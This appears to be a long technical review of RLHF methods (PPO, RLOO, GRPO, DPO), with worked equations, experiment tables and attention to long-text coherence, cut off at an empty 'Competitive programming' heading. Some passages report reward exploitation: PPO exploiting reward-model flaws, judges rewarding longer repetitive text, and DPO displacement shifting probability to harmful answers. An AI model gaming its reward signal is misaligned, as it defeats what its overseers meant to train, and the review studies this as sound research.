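Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In the story task, it read 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote 24 more. After the model was trained on 5,000 human choices, annotators preferred its continuations to the original model's in 88% of cases when the aim was a positive mood and 86% when the aim was vivid description.

The summaries were at most 75 tokens long, and training used 60,000 choices by annotators. Annotators preferred the trained model's summaries to an SFT model's for 97% of Reddit posts and 80% of news articles. They also preferred them to human-written summaries, for 96% of posts and 84% of articles. The model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Summaries consisting of the source's first three sentences beat the model's on both datasets.

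Copying made the summaries more accurate. In a check of 30 texts from each dataset, the trained model's summaries were accurate for 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, compared with 8 and 19 for the SFT model. But Ziegler and colleagues suspected that annotators were using copying as a quick test of accuracy, so the 97% win rate may partly reflect that habit. The result is also poor evidence that the model learned to write coherently, because the sentences it copied were already coherent.

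For the second paper, Stiennon and colleagues trained their annotators closely and collected almost 65,000 comparisons in large batches. The models summarised Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Annotators preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback did better still, and its preference rate was still about 65% after a correction for length. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over the SFT model of the same size.

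Raters in this experiment also scored coherence separately, defined as how easy the summary was to read on its own. The PPO-trained models beat the SFT models on it, but every model scored highly, so SFT had left little incoherence to correct at this length. The largest gains were in coverage of the post's important points.

The researchers also tested what the reward model had learned by giving it pairs in which they had made one text worse on purpose. The flaws in two of these tests resemble failures of long-form coherence.

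| Better text | Worse text | Smaller reward model chose the better | Larger reward model chose the better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Same summary with people's roles reversed | 93% | 97% |
| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences in shuffled order | 68% | 76% |
| Title of the post | Title repeated twice | 85% | 58% |

The larger model detected reversed roles almost perfectly, but it misjudged the order of three sentences in a quarter of cases and barely beat chance at rejecting plain repetition. If a reward model makes such errors on a few dozen tokens, PPO has a weak signal for fixing structure and repetition in longer texts. Stiennon and colleagues nevertheless expected their method to be particularly important for long samples, partly because of exposure bias, but their experiment did not test this.

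The InstructGPT experiment used a much wider range of prompts, mostly from OpenAI's customers. Nearly half asked for open-ended writing, such as a short story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach. About 40 annotators wrote example answers for some 13,000 prompts and ranked answers for 33,000. PPO then used 31,000 prompts without human labels. PPO alone had lowered the model's scores on some standard tests, so Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the objective that kept the model good at predicting ordinary text. This term made little difference to annotators' preferences.

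Annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73% of the time. They also preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. Annotators who had supplied no training data ranked the models similarly, so the gains did not depend on the preferences of the people whose labels trained the reward model.

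The researchers chose among SFT models by reward score, not by the usual measure, loss on unseen examples. That loss began to rise after one pass through the data, but further passes still improved the reward score and human ratings. This is consistent with the earlier finding that perplexity is a poor guide to a model's performance on its own text.

| Paper | Task | Length of text | Human preference |
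|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts and news | Up to 75 tokens | 97% and 80% against SFT |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | Under 48 tokens | 61% against human summaries, compared with 43% for a larger SFT model |
| Ouyang and colleagues | General requests | Up to 1,000 tokens | 73% against SFT |

InstructGPT's answers were usually shorter than the 1,000-token limit. The human example answers averaged 38 tokens for contractors' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. Annotators had instructions to mark down answers that rambled or repeated information from the question. They rated each answer's overall quality and recorded invented facts and failures to follow instructions, but the form had no item for coherence. The 73% win rate is therefore strong evidence that PPO improved short answers, but it gives only weak evidence about the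 structure of long ones.

### The debate over feedback on tokens

The summarisation paper prompted an argument on the discussion forum LessWrong. In *on learning to summarize* (2020), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist separated the paper's idea of collecting human preferences from its idea of using reinforcement learning to maximise a score for a whole text. The paper's results were good but did not show how much each idea had contributed.

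The post's main objection is that an annotator's opinion reaches the model's probabilities too indirectly. Suppose a model writes "Paris, the capital of Canada", and the annotator wants "Canada" to be less probable at that point. In the OpenAI pipeline, the annotator can only mark the whole text as worse. The reward model then has to infer what was wrong with it, and reinforcement learning has to trace the score back to the word. Nostalgebraist argued that it would be simpler to let annotators select the bad token and train the model to make it less likely. Language models already work with probabilities for single tokens, and ordinary next-token training had been enough to make GPT-3 write well.

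One commenter replied that developers would still need a way to convert token labels into a training signal. The commenter saw the proposal as the existing method with a horizon of one step, so that each token is credited only with its immediate reward. nostalgebraist accepted that some versions would look like this, with a KL penalty added, but pointed out, and the commenter agreed, that they would need a reward for every token. If OpenAI's pipeline kept its single reward at the end and used a horizon of one, training would change only the last token.

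Another reply came from the writer Gwern, who had tried OpenAI's earlier method on music written as text and found the reinforcement learning frustrating and unstable. He suspected that his reward model had been too small to learn his tastes from the available examples. Larger models learn more from each example, so the new paper's better results could come from a larger reward model that gave PPO a useful signal. On this explanation, the problem was the quality of the scores, and the pipeline itself did not need to change.

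nostalgebraist conceded that OpenAI's approach makes most sense when people cannot judge quality token by token. Long text often fits that description. An annotator could mark the word "Max" in the story about Rex, and the model judge in ConStory-Bench already quotes the passages that contradict each other. But no single token is responsible when a report drifts from its subject over several pages, or when a story never resolves its plot. Feedback on passages suits contradictions and some repetition, while drift and structural collapse call for a judgement of the whole.

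Another criticism in the post was that the annotators who evaluated the summaries had also supplied the training labels, so their approval was unsurprising. The InstructGPT experiment later partly addressed this by adding annotators who had not supplied training labels.

### Simpler alternatives to PPO

PPO proved hard for others to use. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which reproduces the Reddit summarisation experiment with open models, describes OpenAI's pipeline as challenging to replicate. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that much of PPO's machinery is unnecessary for language models. They proposed a return to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that treats the whole completion as one action. It changes the policy's parameters in the direction

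(R(x, y) − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction that raises the log-probability fastest, and b is a baseline, such as the average of past rewards. With a baseline of 1.0, a completion with a reward of 1.6 becomes more probable, and one with a reward of 0.4 becomes less probable. Since log π(y | x) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, every token in the completion gets the same weight. REINFORCE has no value network or clipping.

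Ahmadian and colleagues argued that the method's reputation for noisy updates came from models that started out weak or untrained. An SFT model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its samples vary much less. In their PPO runs, the reward was highest at λ = 1, where the advantage uses the full final reward, and fell steadily as λ decreased. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm.

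They also tested REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which samples several completions per prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each one. The table shows win rates against the datasets' original completions, as judged by GPT-4. Two open models, Pythia and Llama, wrote the dialogue answers. The last column shows the average length of Llama's answers in tokens.

| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama | Length, Llama |
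|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 61 |
| REINFORCE, running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 17 |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% | 104 |

RLOO beat PPO and DPO in all three settings. But PPO's dialogue answers averaged only 17 tokens, which suggests that its training had gone wrong, and PPO did much better with careful tuning in other research from 2024. DPO's answers were six times as long as PPO's, so comparing the two does not separate quality from length.

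The case for treating a completion as one action is weaker for long text. Ahmadian and colleagues trained their SFT and reward models with a context of 512 tokens, and noise from unrelated passages grows with length even if each token is fairly predictable. A value network could reduce that noise, but only if it made accurate predictions halfway through a story. Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments do not show at what length, if any, a value network would be worth using.

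Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, combines the two designs. It keeps PPO's clipped ratio but replaces the value network with a comparison among G completions of the same prompt. If their rewards are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of completion i is

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁, …, r_G) / (standard deviation of r₁, …, r_G)

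Every token in the completion receives this advantage. In its original form, GRPO maximises

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σₜ min(fᵢₜÂᵢ, clip(fᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âᵢ) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where nᵢ is the number of tokens in completion i and fᵢₜ is the ratio of new to old probability for its token t. The KL penalty is now a separate term instead of a deduction from the reward.

Suppose the policy writes four stories for one prompt, with rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The rewards have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.61.

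| Story | Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.63 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.67 | −0.82 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.67 | −0.82 |

Both methods make story A more probable and stories C and D less probable, and they differ only in scale. Because all four stories answer the same prompt, a difficult prompt does not lower any story's advantage. If all four had the same reward, the advantages would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

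Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify errors in the scores. If four stories get rewards of 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01, the last one gets an advantage of 1.73, larger than story A's, even though its reward is only 0.01 higher than the others. This is a serious weakness if the reward model cannot reliably distinguish between long stories.

Dividing by nᵢ also affects length. If story C has 1,000 tokens and story D has 5,000, each token in D receives a fifth of the penalty that each token in C does, so training discourages bad text less when it is long. GRPO also treats all parts of a story alike. If story D is well written except for a contradiction in its last chapter, the update makes its good opening less probable too, and only other samples with similar openings and better endings can correct this.

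## Direct preference optimisation, 2023

PPO searches by trial and error for the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues gave a formula for that policy in 2019, but nobody could compute it for a real language model. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues rearranged the formula into a loss that trains the policy directly on preference pairs.

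### From the objective to the loss

DPO starts from the same objective as PPO, the average score minus the KL penalty. The formula from 2019 gives the best policy:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

and the sum covers every possible completion. Substituting π_opt into the objective shows why no other policy does better, because the objective becomes

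β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π_opt.

In the earlier case, two completions have scores of 2.0 and 0.5, each has a reference probability of 0.5, and β = 1. Z is 4.52, and the best policy gives the completions probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. Its objective is 1.51, compared with 1.25 for the unchanged reference model and 1.31 for a policy that always writes the higher-scoring completion.

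Z is the obstacle in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ completions of ten tokens alone. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. The second is unknown, but it is the same for every completion of a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so the unknown term cancels:

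P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log[π_opt(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log[π_opt(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)])

In the example, the implicit rewards are log(0.82/0.5) = 0.49 and log(0.18/0.5) = −1.01. Each is lower than the original score by log Z, which is 1.51. They still differ by 1.5, so the predicted preference for the first completion is still 82%.

The last step puts the policy in training, π, in the place of π_opt and fits it to the annotators' choices:

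L = −log σ(β log[π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − β log[π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)])

This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of the score. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. If annotators in the example chose the first completion 82% of the time, minimising the loss would bring the policy's probabilities to 0.82 and 0.18. PPO would reach the same policy by fitting the scores first and then optimising against them.

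The rearrangement does not restrict which preferences a model can learn. Reward functions share the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues proved that exactly one function in each such group has the form of an implicit reward, as long as the reference model gives every completion a nonzero probability.

The equivalence holds for a policy that perfectly fits the preferences over all completions. Real datasets usually contain two completions per prompt, and the loss does not directly constrain the probabilities of any others. Critics later used this gap to construct a counterexample with three completions.

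### How an update changes the policy

Write r̂ for the implicit reward under the current policy. DPO changes the parameters in the direction

β × σ(r̂(x, rejected) − r̂(x, chosen)) × [∇ log π(chosen | x) − ∇ log π(rejected | x)]

The bracket raises the chosen completion's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor σ(…) weights each pair by how well the policy already ranks it. The weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.95 if the rejected completion is ahead by 3, and 0.05 if the chosen one is ahead by 3. Training therefore concentrates on pairs the policy still ranks wrongly.

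Removing the weight can make the model write nonsense. Rafailov and colleagues also tried an older loss called unlikelihood, which raises one probability and lowers the other without this weight. When summarising Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" until the end. The researchers think this happened because the loss lowers the rejected completion's probability without limit. In DPO, the weight shrinks towards zero as the gap between the two completions grows, so training changes their probabilities less and less.

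DPO gives every token in the chosen completion the same upward weight and every token in the rejected one the same downward weight, much as in REINFORCE. Identical openings cancel out, so if two stories about Rex match word for word until one has "Max" instead of "Rex", training acts only from that word onwards. Two independently written stories share no such opening, so the update also makes the good passages of the rejected story less probable.

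The weight also shrinks much faster for long texts, because log-probabilities add up over tokens. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of each chosen token by 0.005 and lowered that of each rejected token by 0.005. For two answers of 50 tokens, the implicit rewards differ by 0.05 and the weight is still 0.49, but for two stories of 5,000 tokens, they differ by 5 and the weight is 0.007. A slight shift in style across the whole story could change each token's probability by this half a per cent, which brings the loss close to zero before the model has learned anything about a contradiction in the last chapter.

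### What the model sees during training

For each pair in the dataset, the policy and the reference model compute the probability of both completions, token by token, and DPO updates the policy to reduce the loss. DPO supplies the bad examples that SFT lacks. As in SFT, however, each prefix comes from a finished text, so the model does not continue its own text during training.

Preference pairs generated by the SFT model leave less exposure bias because they contain that model's own errors. If a chosen story contains an error and then recovers from it, it also gives the model an example of a repair. However, the dataset stays fixed while the policy changes during training, so a policy that has learned to avoid one kind of error may still begin to make another that no pair contains.

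Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling completions from the SFT model as the standard procedure, but they expected developers to reuse public datasets and did so themselves. Their summarisation pairs came from a different, similarly trained SFT model, and their dialogue pairs came from an unidentified language model. When the original SFT model is unavailable, they recommend first fine-tuning a model on the chosen completions and using it as the reference. This narrows the gap between the reference model and the data, although the reference model still did not generate the pairs.

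### The original experiments

The first DPO experiments covered three tasks, all with short outputs. In one, GPT-2 was trained to continue film reviews positively from openings of two to eight tokens. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the researchers could measure how well each method solved the shared objective. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed all six possible pairs from each set. Across 22 training runs with different settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence from the reference model. It also beat a version of PPO that used the classifier itself as its reward model, so PPO's shortfall in that comparison came from its optimisation and not from errors in the reward.

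For Reddit summaries, the researchers used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best temperature. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's varied much less. When the two models summarised news articles without further training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

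Human raters also compared several sets of Reddit summaries with the PPO model's summaries at temperature 0. GPT-4 judged the same comparisons with two prompts, one of which included concision as a criterion. The table shows how often each set won.

| Summaries | Human raters | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concision prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 58% | 47% | 54% |
| SFT, temperature 0.25 | 43% | 27% | 32% |
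| PPO, temperature 1 | 17% | 13% | 12% |

With the simple prompt, GPT-4 preferred PPO to DPO, whereas human raters preferred DPO. Rafailov and colleagues had noticed that this prompt made GPT-4 favour longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so it was rewarding repetition, which is a failure of coherence. The human preference was not very firm either, as raters agreed with one another on only 65% of the DPO comparisons. Raters also preferred the SFT model's summaries to PPO's 43% of the time, so this PPO run had improved only modestly on SFT.

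In the third task, Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, answered requests from a dataset of 170,000 conversations. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the dataset's preferred ones, as judged by GPT-4. It did about as well as drawing 128 answers from a fine-tuned model and keeping the one with the highest reward. The researchers treated this 128-answer method as a rough substitute for PPO, because they could not get a public PPO model to outperform the base Pythia model.

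In one example from this task, GPT-4 preferred an incoherent answer from the DPO model to the dataset's chosen answer because it was more detailed. The user had asked for help with an essay on the American civil rights movement. The DPO model wrote that the movement had contributed to its own rise and that African Americans were then the country's dominant ethnic group, and it was still suggesting essay topics when it reached the length limit. A tendency towards longer answers complicates many later comparisons of DPO with other methods.

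These experiments showed that DPO, a much simpler method than PPO, could match it on short text with almost no tuning. They were weaker evidence that DPO was better, because the PPO baselines were poor or missing. The experiments also did not measure coherence separately.

### When the chosen text becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both completions become less probable. If β is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +1 for the chosen completion and −2 for the rejected one, the loss is 0.55. If further training moves them to −3 and −10, the loss drops to 0.40, although the policy now gives the chosen completion only 5% of its reference probability.

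Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, called this likelihood displacement. They describe it as benign if the completions that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In their simplest experiments, they trained a model on one prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo, a small model, learned to prefer "No" to "Never", its probability for "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" became more likely.

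Researchers found the same problem in safety training. They had Llama 3 8B write two answers to each unsafe prompt and marked refusals as better than compliant answers. DPO on these pairs cut the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, and some of the probability moved to harmful answers.

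In long writing, a fall in the chosen text's probability can be harmless, because any particular story of 1,000 tokens has a tiny probability and a good model should spread its probability over many other good stories. The danger is that the lost probability shifts to stories that repeat or contradict themselves. Razin and colleagues say it is hard to describe in general which completions gain probability, and they used refusals in their experiments because the results are easy to sort into good and bad.

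The logarithm in the loss is one of several contributors to displacement. Cutting a rejected completion's probability from 0.10 to 0.01 lowers its log-probability by 2.3, while raising the chosen completion's probability by the same amount, from 0.10 to 0.19, raises its log-probability by only 0.64. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can keep reducing the loss just by lowering the rejected completion's probability, whatever happens to the chosen one's.

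Similar completions make the problem worse, because an update that lowers one also affects the other. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls this effect semantic spillover. In a small test, one update on a pair had almost no effect on an independently written answer to the same prompt. Razin and colleagues developed a measure of similarity from the model's embeddings. If H⁺ is the sum of the embeddings at each position in the chosen completion, and H⁻ is the same for the rejected one, the measure is

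CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

where the dot multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. The higher the score, the more the chosen completions fell in probability, and in the groups with the lowest scores they rose. The number of edits needed to turn one completion into the other, which earlier researchers had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

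In high-scoring pairs, the rejected completion was often longer than the chosen one. Almost all the embeddings pointed in broadly similar directions, so extra tokens in the rejected text increased the first term of the score. Preference data for long writing could contain many such pairs if annotators reject stories for rambling. Pairs of stories that differ only by one contradiction are also risky. They focus the update on the mistake, but their embedding sums are almost equal, and displacement becomes more likely as the sums become more alike.

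A third explanation concerns the SFT that comes before DPO. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, observed that the average implicit reward over the reference model's own completions is

−β KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The average implicit reward of completions sampled from the reference model is zero at the start of training and negative as soon as the policy changes. Developers often create the reference model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen completions, so those completions are typical of its output and should become less likely on average. In the 2024 experiments, the chosen completions' implicit rewards fell when SFT came first and stayed above zero when it did not. On this account, some drop in the likelihood of the chosen completions is a normal consequence of improving on the SFT model.

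*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes research by Ren and Sutherland in which lowering the probability of rejected completions concentrated probability on the most likely token at each position. If this happened in long text, ordinary sampling would behave more like greedy decoding, which made GPT-2 repeat itself heavily. The experiments on displacement have not tested whether this concentration causes repetition in long text.

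### Attempts to prevent displacement

A simple remedy adds an SFT term for the chosen completion to the DPO loss:

L = L_DPO − α log π(chosen | x)

The constant α sets the strength of the term. The second part of the loss now rises when the chosen completion becomes less likely. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, a term of this kind largely stopped the decline. It also prevented the drop in refusals in the Llama experiment, but Razin and colleagues increased the refusal rate more by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores.

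Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, traced the problem to the KL penalty. They showed that the DPO loss stays the same if the penalty covers only the completions in the dataset. Under that narrower penalty, the best policy gives both completions in a pair at most 37% of their reference probability if some completion outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. This condition almost always holds for long texts, because two stories are very unlikely to include the best possible one.

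Their alternative, SquaredPO, divides β for each completion by the ratio π/π_ref. If a chosen completion falls to half its reference probability, its β doubles, which pulls the completion back more strongly. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on Reddit summaries for up to four passes through the data. GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries with the original model's.

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
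|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Of the chosen summaries that DPO had made less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three. The figure for SquaredPO was 4.21%. The new loss prevented the damage from long training, but it barely improved on the original model, and DPO was slightly ahead after one pass.

Displacement seems to do the most harm when few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups saw DPO reduce performance in mathematics and reasoning, where most alternatives to a correct answer are wrong. Displacement should be less harmful in fiction, because many different stories can be coherent, but a report that must stay consistent with its own figures throughout is closer to the mathematical case.

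The proposed fixes to DPO may make little difference for general use. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a comparison by Li (2026) in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original DPO after a statistical correction for the number of tests.

### Rewards for single tokens

DPO's derivation treats the whole completion as one action, but the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. Each token therefore has its own share:

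r̂ₜ = β log[π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)]

where sₜ is again the prompt and the text so far. Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that these shares have a precise meaning for the best policy. They are equal to

rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is the token's own reward and V is the reward still to come under that policy, net of the KL penalty. This is the quantity δ that PPO estimates with a value network, except that PPO also subtracts the current token's KL penalty. In the earlier example, the share of the wrong name "Max" is therefore −0.7. A perfectly trained DPO model would thus assign credit to single tokens without a value network.

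Actual training puts much weaker constraints on each word's share of the reward. The loss depends only on the total for each completion, so a penalty of −0.7 on "Max" gives the same loss as a penalty of −0.007 on each of 100 harmless words. The model can learn which words are at fault only by generalising from many pairs. If changed names appear mostly in rejected stories, and the surrounding words appear equally often in chosen and rejected ones, the penalty should end up mostly on the names.

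Rafailov and colleagues tested this with Pythia on a Reddit post about a job interview. They took a correct summary and changed the salary offer from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The DPO-trained model's token rewards changed mainly at these two errors. The evidence is a few such examples, and the summary was only a few dozen words long.

Other researchers found that DPO assigned credit to tokens less precisely. In an example from *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), it gave most tokens nearly the same reward. It gave lower rewards to several obvious errors, such as a wrong number, but missed subtler differences between the two answers.

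In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) found that the rewards also shift during training. Only 56% of the tokens with the largest rewards overlapped between an early and a late stage. Earlier researchers had seen large rewards on punctuation and line breaks, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to measuring too early. Rewards were noisiest where the reference model's next-token predictions were uncertain, which happens often in open-ended stories.

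Zhao and colleagues then weighted tokens in DPO by the size of their rewards and the reference model's certainty, updating the weights throughout training. Llama 3 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 40.8% with plain DPO to 50.6%, but its MT-Bench score fell from 8.2 to 6.9 out of 10.

Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO) passes the token rewards to PPO. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, first trained a model with DPO and then used its log-ratios to reward each token that a second model wrote. The reward for token t is

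β₁ log[π_dpo(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)] − β₂ log[π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)]

and the last token also receives an ordinary reward model's score. PPO then gets a signal at every token, while the policy still trains on its own text.

Zhong and colleagues also moved the rewards to the end of each sentence or to the end of the answer, to find out whether their position mattered. All the models in the table started from the same SFT version of Llama 3 8B. The win rates are corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

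| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.2% | 9.2% |
| DPO | 17.4% | 13.2% |
| PPO | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| RTO, all rewards at the end | 21.1% | 13.1% |
| RTO, rewards after each sentence | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| RTO, rewards at each token | 27.0% | 20.3% |

Another version kept the token rewards but subtracted their total at the last token, so the whole answer's reward came only from the reward model. It scored 27.5% and 19.2%, about the same as full RTO. The DPO model therefore helped PPO mainly by indicating where in an answer reward was likely to be gained or lost, and its score for the whole answer added little. RTO also matched PPO's final result with an eighth of the data.

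These results suggest that DPO could help with credit assignment, PPO's main difficulty with long text. But none of these experiments tested whether the token rewards stay accurate over thousands of tokens, and errors become harder to find as a text gets longer. Suppose the rewards for harmless tokens are normally distributed, and the reward for a wrong name is three standard deviations below their mean. In a text of 50 tokens, the expected number of harmless tokens with a reward that low is 0.07, so the mistake is easy to identify. In a text of 5,000 tokens, the expected number is about seven, so most of the tokens that look like mistakes are harmless.

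A wrong name is the easiest error to penalise because it is in a single token. To penalise a contradiction between chapters one and nine, the DPO model must connect a sentence in each, and its training pairs must include enough texts in which such a contradiction decided the preference label. Some later methods therefore apply DPO to single steps or sections of a text, where each preference has fewer possible causes.

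## Head-to-head tests of PPO and DPO, 2024

By early 2024, many of the models that did best on academic benchmarks used DPO, while the best-known commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Claude, used PPO. To explain the discrepancy, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that DPO has a theoretical weakness and that poor tuning had held PPO back. Later that year, in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models with both methods on the same preference pairs and compared them on 11 benchmarks. PPO beat DPO in both studies, by a wide margin in competitive programming and a narrow one in most other tests.

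### Which policies fit the preference pairs

Xu and colleagues proved that every policy PPO can produce also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot produce all the policies that minimise it. The theorem assumes perfect training, in which the reward model fits the preference pairs as well as possible and PPO finds the best policy for that reward model.

The derivation of DPO shows that the best policy for a reward model has the same loss on the preference pairs as the reward model itself. That loss is already as low as possible, so the policy is also a valid solution for DPO, even if PPO found it by exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

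For the second half, the researchers gave an example with three possible completions and one preference pair, in which the annotator chose A over B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a and b are the policy's probabilities for A and B, the DPO loss is

L = log(1 + (b/a)^β)

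The DPO loss is lowest when b is zero, whatever a is. A policy that writes C 90% of the time can therefore have the lowest possible loss, although no annotator judged C. PPO cannot produce that policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for a completion that the reference model never writes.

The strict separation disappears with real language models, because they give every completion a nonzero probability. Suppose the reference model gives C a probability of 1% and splits the rest equally, with β at 0.1. PPO's best policy produces C nine times as often as A if the reward model scores C just 0.61 higher. The pairs do not rule out such a score, because they do not include C. If C had a reference probability of one in a million, its score would have to be 1.53 higher to produce the same ratio. PPO still has some protection, because it samples completions from outside the dataset and applies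 the KL penalty to them.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, also objected that the example lets the implicit reward be wrong by any amount and assumes that annotators always choose A, which requires an infinite difference in reward under the Bradley–Terry model. They proved a version without these assumptions. If β is 0.1 and the implicit rewards of A and B are each only 0.01 too low, the probabilities of A and B add up to 90.5%, and the other 9.5% goes to C. Their proof still requires a completion that the reference model never writes. For PPO, they showed that if all scores lie between −R and R, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β.

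DPO can fail even when the reference model covers every completion. In an example from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), DPO can move towards the best policy or away from it, depending on how often annotators compared each pair of completions.

Xu and colleagues also found the problem in a small experiment without zero probabilities. They trained tiny networks on eight prompts with eight possible completions each. Some completions were missing from the data, and DPO raised the probability of one of them from 11% to 23%. The reward model overrated some of the missing completions too, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

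### Dialogue and safety

For dialogue, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B, an open Meta model, on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations also used in the original DPO experiments. They also tested iterative DPO, in which the model writes new answers, a reward model ranks them, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts, judging each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted inconsistent verdicts as ties.

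| Comparison | First method wins | Ties | Second method wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO against SFT | 58 | 29 | 13 |
| DPO against SFT | 53 | 31 | 16 |
| PPO against DPO | 42 | 28 | 30 |
| PPO against iterative DPO | 36 | 36 | 28 |

Both methods beat SFT by far more than PPO beat DPO. With so few prompts, two equally good models would produce a gap of 42 to 30 or wider about a fifth of the time. Human raters also preferred PPO, by 45 to 29 over DPO and 38 to 33 over iterative DPO, but they agreed with GPT-4 only about 60% of the time.

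The safety experiments showed how much DPO depends on a match between the preference data and the model's earlier training data. The preference pairs came from SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, while the starting model was trained on different instructions. DPO's answers were safe 55.4% of the time, compared with 99.5% for PPO. Extra SFT on safe answers from SafeRLHF raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs whose answers were both safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%, and four rounds of iterative DPO raised it to 99.9%.

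These results partly fit the prediction that PPO's advantage shrinks when DPO trains on the model's own text. The safety gap closed and the dialogue gap narrowed. But iterative DPO remained much less helpful than PPO, scoring −2.96 against +1.69 on a scale where zero is the performance of SafeRLHF's official model. Iterative DPO also used a reward model to label the new pairs, so the source of the text was not the only change.

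### Competitive programming

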